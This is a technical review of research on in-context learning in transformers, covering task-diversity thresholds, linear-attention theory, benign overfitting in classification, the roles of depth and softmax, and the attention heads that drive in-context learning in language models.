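A model gains little from memorizing a task that appears only once in training. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew a fixed list of weight vectors and reused it throughout training, with fresh inputs and noise each time. Their main model was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained on 128 million prompts with 8-dimensional inputs and up to 16 examples.

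The transformer was compared with two predictors. The memorizing predictor, which is the best one for the training tasks, averages the weight vectors of all those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit the context. Ridge regression is the best predictor for new tasks. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression.

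The clearest evidence of a threshold came from training on more prompts without adding tasks. This moved the transformer away from ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. Above the threshold, the transformer thus learned to solve new tasks even though memorizing the training tasks would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues suspect implicit regularization, one of the ideas the collaboration started from, but they didn't identify the mechanism in their experiments.

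The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the dimension, reaching about 65,000 tasks in 32 dimensions. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks in 8 dimensions, which fits the idea that a smaller model has less room to memorize.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) calculates how a linear attention layer behaves when tasks repeat. It fixes a set of $n$ prompts built from $T$ distinct tasks, with inputs that vary equally in all directions, and finds the weights that minimize the training loss plus a small penalty. It then lets $d$ go to infinity, with $N$ and $T$ growing in proportion to $d$ and $n$ in proportion to $d^2$.

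They measure memorization by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on the training tasks. With long contexts, many prompts and little noise, the gap is about $1 - T/d$ when $T$ is below $d$, and zero above it. This is plausible geometrically because fewer than $d$ weight vectors leave some directions that no training task uses, so the layer never learns to use labels that depend on them. The memorizing predictor would need a number of tasks exponential in $d$ to do well on new ones.

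The calculation also predicts double descent in the number of prompts. Without the penalty, the error rises to a sharp peak when $n$ is about $d^2$, where the layer has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Lu, Letey and colleagues also saw these peaks in small softmax transformers, at values of $n$ that grew roughly as $d^2$. They don't expect double descent when every training step uses new data, as is nearly the case for large language models. Parts of their derivation are heuristic, though simulations agree well with the formulas.

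Neither of these papers came from the collaboration, and their settings differ from that of Wu and colleagues in ways that affect what the number of tasks means:

| | Wu and colleagues | Raventós and colleagues | Lu, Letey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of each task | One prompt | Many fresh prompts | Repeats within a fixed set of prompts |
| Model | One linear layer | Eight-layer transformer | One linear layer |
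| Training | One pass | New prompts at every step | Exact minimum on the fixed set |
| Result | Error of at most order $d^2/T$ for equal variances | Threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for $d = 8$ | Transition at $T = d$ |
| Basis | Proof | Experiment | Partly heuristic calculation |

Wu and colleagues present their theorem as support for the findings of Raventós and colleagues. The theorem supports the general point that a limited number of tasks can be enough, but it can't explain the threshold, because in its setting extra tasks only reduce the noise in $A$, and there is no list of repeated tasks to memorize.

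The linear calculation produces a transition at one task per dimension, compared with roughly 2,000 per dimension in the eight-layer transformer. A deep transformer can probably store a much longer list of tasks than a single matrix can. The two studies also measure different things, one the gap in error and the other the direction the model moves with more training. In a two-block softmax transformer, Lu, Letey and colleagues found that the gap in error nearly closed at slightly less than one task per dimension. The threshold therefore depends on the model and the measure. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* extends the linear calculation to training tasks that favour some directions and test tasks that follow a different pattern.

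### A weight vector shared by all tasks

In all these settings the weight vectors average to zero, so the tasks have nothing in common on average. Real tasks often share something, so Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) draw the weight vectors around a non-zero average $\bar w$ in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*. This paper also acknowledges the collaboration's awards.

A sensible method would start from $\bar w$ and use the context to correct it. One preconditioned gradient step from that starting point predicts

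$$\hat y = \Big\langle \bar w - A\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M \left(\langle \bar w, x_i\rangle - y_i\right)x_i,\; x_{\text{query}}\Big\rangle.$$

Linear attention can compute the correction, which depends on the context, but it can't add the starting prediction $\langle \bar w, x_{\text{query}}\rangle$, because it has no direct way to move the query's input into the query's label slot. It can only approximate this term from the context inputs, which introduces sampling noise.

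An MLP layer can do this, since it acts on the query's token alone. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett use a linear MLP layer, which multiplies each token by two matrices with no nonlinearity between them. The layer can store $\bar w$ in its weights and add $\langle \bar w, x_{\text{query}}\rangle$ to the label slot. They prove that the best combination of linear attention and a linear MLP layer computes the gradient step above, and that its error doesn't depend on $\bar w$.

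Without the MLP layer, the smallest possible error is higher by at least

$$\frac{2}{3(M+1)}\;\bar w^\top\Lambda\,\bar w.$$

No choice of attention weights avoids this extra error at a given context length, though it can disappear as the context grows. The extra error can be severe when the shared vector is large. For example, with 20 dimensions, 40 noiseless examples, $\Lambda = I$, and weight vectors in which each coordinate has mean 10 and variance 1, the extra error is at least 32.5. The best attention-only layer then has a squared error of at least 39, compared with 20 for ignoring the context and predicting with $\bar w$, and 6.9 for the best layer with an MLP.

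Zhang, Wu and Bartlett ran an experiment in the same setting with six-layer GPT-2 models, with and without their MLP layers. The losses were:

| Average weight vector | With MLP layers | Without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 10 in every coordinate | 0.013 | 8.871 |

The large shared vector raised the loss about fourfold with MLP layers and about 370-fold without them. This fits the theory, but unlike the theorem's one-layer model, these networks have six layers, a softmax and nonlinear MLP layers. Removing the MLP layers also raised the loss when the average was zero, where the theorem gives no reason to expect a gap. The MLP layers must therefore do more in these networks than store a shared vector.

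For the linear model, Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also show that the best combination of attention and an MLP matches the optimal predictor up to constant factors, again when the signal is not large relative to the noise. The optimal predictor is ridge regression that shrinks towards $\bar w$ instead of zero.

For training, they prove only that gradient flow with unlimited tasks finds the best starting point and $A$ if it trains those two quantities directly. The loss is not convex in both together, but for any fixed $A$ it is strongly convex in the starting point. The proof first shows that the starting point converges to $\bar w$, after which the loss is nearly convex in $A$. The full block spreads the same quantities over several attention and MLP matrices, and the paper doesn't prove that training all of them reaches the same solution. It also doesn't establish how many tasks are needed to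 learn $\bar w$, because the method of Wu and colleagues relies on a convex loss.

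## Do the results carry over to nonlinear transformers and large language models?

The results carry over in part. A linear attention layer trained on classification also learns a preconditioned gradient step, and researchers can describe some deeper and softmax models in similar terms. The link to large language models is much weaker, because experiments trace most of their ability to learn from a few examples to attention heads that the theorems don't describe.

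### Classification with wrong labels

*Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (Frei and Vardi, 2024) extends the theory from regression to classification. Frei helped prove the convergence theorem for linear attention, and Vardi was a postdoctoral fellow of the collaboration from 2022 to 2024, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The depths of machine learning*. Neither is a listed member of the collaboration, and their paper doesn't acknowledge the collaboration's awards.

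Each of their tasks has a hidden vector $\mu$ of length $R$ that points in a random direction. The two classes form clouds of points around $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so an input with label $y = \pm 1$ is $x = y\mu + z$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise. Like Wu and colleagues, Frei and Vardi train the matrix $A$ directly. The predicted class is the sign of

$$\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\Big)^\top A\, x_{\text{query}}.$$

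They train with the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the score for the correct class grows, so the entries of $A$ grow without limit. A 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues implies that $A$ becomes proportional to the max-margin solution. This is the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries among those that give every training query a score of at least 1 for its correct class. Many other matrices also classify all the training prompts correctly, but gradient descent converges to the direction of this one without any explicit penalty. This is the implicit regularization of the collaboration's second hypothesis.

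When the noise is equal in all directions, the theorem requires easy training tasks, with $R$ well above $\sqrt d$. One labelled example per training prompt is then enough, and the number of training tasks can be as low as about $\sqrt d$ if the test conditions are good. The trained layer can handle test tasks much harder than its training tasks, since the length $\tilde R$ of the hidden vector in a test task can be far below $\sqrt d$. The layer needs $d/\tilde R^4$ examples for such a task, up to constants and logarithms.

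Frei and Vardi also flip some labels in the test prompt, although the training prompts had no wrong labels. They prove that the layer can then show benign overfitting, meaning it fits the wrong labels and still classifies new points almost as well as possible. Statisticians had already found this behaviour in least squares and other methods. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, three members of the collaboration, surveyed the subject in 2021.

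To see how it works, suppose $A$ is the identity, which the trained matrix resembles in some respects. Put context example $k$ back in as the query. Its score in favour of the label shown in the prompt, multiplied by $M$, is

$$\|x_k\|^2 + \sum_{i \ne k} y_i y_k \langle x_i, x_k\rangle.$$

The first term comes from the example's match with itself and is about $d + \tilde R^2$. If the example's label is wrong, each correctly labelled example subtracts about $\tilde R^2$, and each other mislabelled example adds about $\tilde R^2$. In high dimensions the first term can outweigh all the rest, so the layer repeats the wrong label. A new point isn't in the context, so it has no such term, and the correctly labelled majority determines its predicted class.

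For example, take 10,000 dimensions and 20 examples, two of them mislabelled:

| Length of hidden vector $\tilde R$ | Average score for the wrong label on a mislabelled example | Accuracy on new points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,856 | 63% |
| 15 | 6,400 | over 99.9% |
| 30 | −4,400 | over 99.9% |

The middle row shows benign overfitting. In the first row, the layer repeats the wrong labels and does poorly on new points, and in the last, it corrects the wrong labels. Frei and Vardi saw the same three regimes in experiments with only 300 steps of gradient descent, so the effect doesn't require infinitely long training.

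The paper illustrates the idea with a prompt that lists countries and capitals, some of them wrong. In this hypothetical example, the model repeats the errors for the listed countries but gives the right capital for others. The example shows what the theorem would mean in language, but the paper doesn't test it on a language model. The theorem needs far more dimensions than examples, and it doesn't cover training on wrong labels, where there may be no matrix that fits every prompt.

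*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), which Frei co-wrote, finds that linear transformers trained on regression tend to learn solutions that generalize well but are not robust to adversarial changes to the examples in the context. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies adversarial training for classification tasks like those of Frei and Vardi.

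Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, relaxed the requirement on the training signal from above $\sqrt d$ to roughly a constant. They also placed all the tasks' hidden vectors in the same unknown $k$-dimensional subspace. Any method that uses only the context needs on the order of $d/\tilde R^4$ examples. The trained layer needs about $k/\tilde R^4$, up to logarithmic factors, nearly as few as the best method that is given the subspace in advance. In an experiment with $d = 500$, $k = 30$ and 20,000 training tasks, the layer outperformed two methods that used only the context and came close to one that was given the subspace.

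### More context and more tasks

Magen and Vardi's layer learns the subspace from its training tasks and the hidden vector from the prompt. Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning*, found that a model can learn in one of these ways without the other. Their paper counts as the collaboration's work because Belkin is an author. They call improvement with longer prompts context-scaling and improvement with more training tasks task-scaling. A linear attention layer improves in both ways.

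They compared an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer with a two-layer feed-forward network that has no attention and receives the whole prompt as one long vector. On linear regression, both improved with more training tasks. Only the transformer improved as the context grew from 5 to 40 examples, and the feed-forward network sometimes got worse. One plausible reason is that the feed-forward network has separate weights for each position in the prompt, so every extra example adds more weights to learn.

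To find out what the transformer was using, they simplified it by fixing all the key, query and value matrices to the identity, so that attention compared tokens without trained weights of its own. The simplified model did about as well as GPT-2-style models on linear regression with one or two noise levels, sparse linear functions, two-layer neural networks and decision trees. Its other weights were still trained, so its later layers compared tokens that earlier layers had learned to transform.

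A single attention step of this kind can act as a kernel smoother, which predicts a weighted average of the context labels:

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i K(x_{\text{query}}, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x_{\text{query}}, x_i)}.$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. One choice, known as the Hilbert estimate, is $K(x, x') = 1/\|x - x'\|^d$, which has no parameters to train or tune. With this kernel, the prediction converges to the best possible one for almost any task as the context grows.

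The guarantee is broad, but it is weak because it doesn't bound the number of examples needed. It also doesn't apply directly to standard attention. The softmax corresponds to an exponential kernel, and if the kernel's width is fixed, it averages over a neighbourhood of the same size however many examples there are.

Since the smoother uses only the prompt, extra training tasks can't improve it. Abedsoltan and colleagues confirmed this by training feed-forward networks. Networks given only the smoothed features improved with longer context but not with more training tasks, while networks given only the raw prompt showed the opposite pattern. Networks given both inputs improved with both longer context and more tasks.

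### What depth adds

Abedsoltan and colleagues also found that one-layer transformers need more data than deep ones, but left the reason as an open question. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) partly explains this for linear transformers. Rong Ge, a co-author, covered the work in the September 2024 talk to the two collaborations. The paper acknowledges a different NSF award from the Berkeley group's.

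Vladymyrov and colleagues let the amount of label noise vary from prompt to prompt. The best prediction then shrinks more toward zero on noisier prompts. With $N$ examples, standard Gaussian inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best prediction is roughly $N/(N+\sigma^2)$ times the least-squares prediction. For 20 examples, this factor is 95% when $\sigma = 1$ and 69% when $\sigma = 3$. The single linear layer in the earlier theorems uses the same $A$ for every prompt, so it can't adjust the shrinkage to the noise.

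Several layers can adjust to the noise level in two ways. Noisier labels are larger on average, so a layer can use the sum of the squared labels to estimate the noise and shrink the labels accordingly. Two layers together can also take a smaller gradient step when the noise is high. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that, with two possible noise levels and unlimited context, two layers with suitable weights can match the best ridge regression.

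They then trained models of one to seven layers on ten-dimensional problems with 20 examples, drawing $\sigma$ uniformly between zero and a maximum. When the maximum was 4 or more, four-layer models beat ridge regression with the noise estimated from the prompt. Models with five or more layers matched or beat a version of ridge regression whose noise estimate they had tuned for each problem. A restricted model that could take gradient steps but couldn't adjust to the noise did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed penalty. According to the Simons Foundation's summary of Ge's talk, a linear transformer can also use a description of the task to improve its predictions.

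Depth also makes more accurate solutions possible. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that some linear transformers solve least squares to accuracy $\varepsilon$ with a number of layers of order

$$\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the inputs vary. After the first few layers, each additional one roughly doubles the number of correct digits, whereas ordinary gradient descent adds about the same number of digits at each step. This makes it less surprising that the twelve-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues came so close to least squares, though the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist.

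A linear transformer of this kind, whatever its depth, predicts the inner product of the query with a weight vector that depends on the context in a complicated way. Because this prediction is linear in the query, the model can't learn even a simple quadratic function of the inputs. Nonlinear tasks therefore need a softmax, an MLP layer or some other nonlinearity.

### What the softmax adds

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, studied a single attention layer on a nonlinear classification task. Each task has several hidden vectors, one per class, and each input belongs to the class of the nearest one. All the inputs have length one. Let $y_i$ be a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. With suitable weights, the two kinds of layer compute these class scores:

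$$\text{linear:}\;\; \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_i y_i \langle x_i, x_{\text{query}}\rangle \qquad \text{softmax:}\;\; c\sum_i y_i\, \frac{e^{\langle x_i, x_{\text{query}}\rangle/h^2}}{\sum_j e^{\langle x_j, x_{\text{query}}\rangle/h^2}}.$$

The linear formula is one gradient step from zero on the usual classification loss. The softmax formula is also a gradient step, but for a predictor that is linear in a much larger set of features computed from the inputs. A kernel gives the inner products between these features, so the method is called kernel gradient descent. For inputs of length one, the exponential in the numerator is, up to a constant factor, a kernel that decays with distance at a rate set by the width $h$. The denominator makes the step size smaller when many context points lie near the query.

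The softmax formula also equals a constant times the kernel smoother of Abedsoltan and colleagues. "A step of kernel gradient descent" and "a weighted vote of nearby labels" are therefore two descriptions of the same calculation, and evidence that a trained layer computes it supports both equally.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained both kinds of layer and found that the layers' predictions closely matched the formulas. The softmax layer did better than the other layer on harder versions of the task, and removing either the kernel's shape or the adaptive step size hurt its performance. They didn't prove that training must lead to these weights.

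Guarantees for nonlinear regression have also begun to appear, for example in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2025). Magen and Vardi describe a 2024 result in which Oko and colleagues add a nonlinear MLP layer to linear attention. The label is a nonlinear function of $\langle \mu, x\rangle$, where $\mu$ lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the required prompt length depends on $k$, not $d$. Magen and Vardi call the training procedure somewhat artificial because it trains the MLP layer first and the attention layer afterwards.

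Each of the main results relaxes some of the original assumptions and keeps others:

| Work | Assumptions dropped | Assumptions kept | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and Vardi | Regression, unlimited tasks | One linear layer, direct training of $A$ | Proof about training |
| Abedsoltan and colleagues | Linear tasks, trained attention weights | Synthetic tasks | Experiments, and a proof for unlimited context |
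| Vladymyrov and colleagues | One layer, fixed noise level | Linear attention, linear tasks | Proofs that weights exist, and experiments |
| Dragutinović and colleagues | Regression, linear attention | One layer, no MLP, synthetic tasks | Proofs that weights exist, and experiments |

Only Frei and Vardi prove where gradient descent ends up, and they do so for the simplest model in the table.

### Attention heads in language models

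Some researchers have made the bolder claim that GPT models "secretly perform gradient descent" when they learn from a prompt. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) examines whether pretrained models do this. The regression theorems can't settle the question because they cover models trained on prompts of input-label pairs, whereas a language model learns to predict ordinary text.

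A more direct approach is to look for the parts of a language model that carry out in-context learning. Each attention layer contains several heads, which are copies of the attention operation with their own weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the head predicts "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

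Another candidate is the function-vector head. Its output contains a compact representation of the task. Researchers can add this representation to the model's computation to make the model perform the task without examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The Simons Foundation lists Steinhardt as a member of THEORINET.

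To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts for a given task. They then shuffled the labels in the prompts, which hides the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the correct answer.

Next, they disabled the top-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test without disabling those heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still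 reduced it a lot.

The earlier work reached a different conclusion partly because it instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models. The earlier work also concentrated on small models, and in the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for accuracy. The two kinds are also related, since many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, and none changed in the other direction.

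A function vector loosely resembles the average of label times input in the linear theory, which also summarizes the task in one vector. But these experiments don't show that a function vector comes from a gradient step. If adding a vector makes a model perform a task with no examples, the model must already be able to do the task, so this looks more like recognizing a familiar task than learning a new one.

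### Statistical and mechanistic accounts

The theorems mostly give the error a model achieves and how much data it needs to reach that error, while the head experiments mostly identify which components produce the answer and how. For one linear layer, the formula for $A$ provides both the statistical and the mechanistic account, because it determines the error and describes the trained weights.

In larger models, results about accuracy are separate from results about how the model computes its answers. Garg and colleagues measured how close a twelve-layer transformer came to least squares without knowing what its layers computed. Yin and Steinhardt identified the attention heads that matter for in-context learning, but their results don't predict how accuracy will change with the number of examples. Similar error is weak evidence that a transformer and a known algorithm work the same way,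 since quite different calculations can be equally accurate.

This distinction is also the best defence of the theory. The theorems describe a case simple enough to solve, and they don't imply that language models run gradient descent. Vladymyrov and colleagues, who extend the gradient-descent account, call the exact mechanism in pretrained language models a major open problem. On this view, the simple models are useful because they show what each part of a transformer can contribute. The defence is sound, but it means that the theory's relevance to language models is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

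*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) combines the two kinds of account in a setting closer to language. It trains small transformers on sequences from random Markov chains, in which each token's probability depends only on the token before it. The models first treat all tokens as equally likely, then base their predictions on how often each token has appeared in the context. They then switch rapidly to the correct method, which counts how often each token has followed the current one. The attention heads that do this counting are a statistical version of induction heads. The paper finds evidence that the simpler method may delay their formation.
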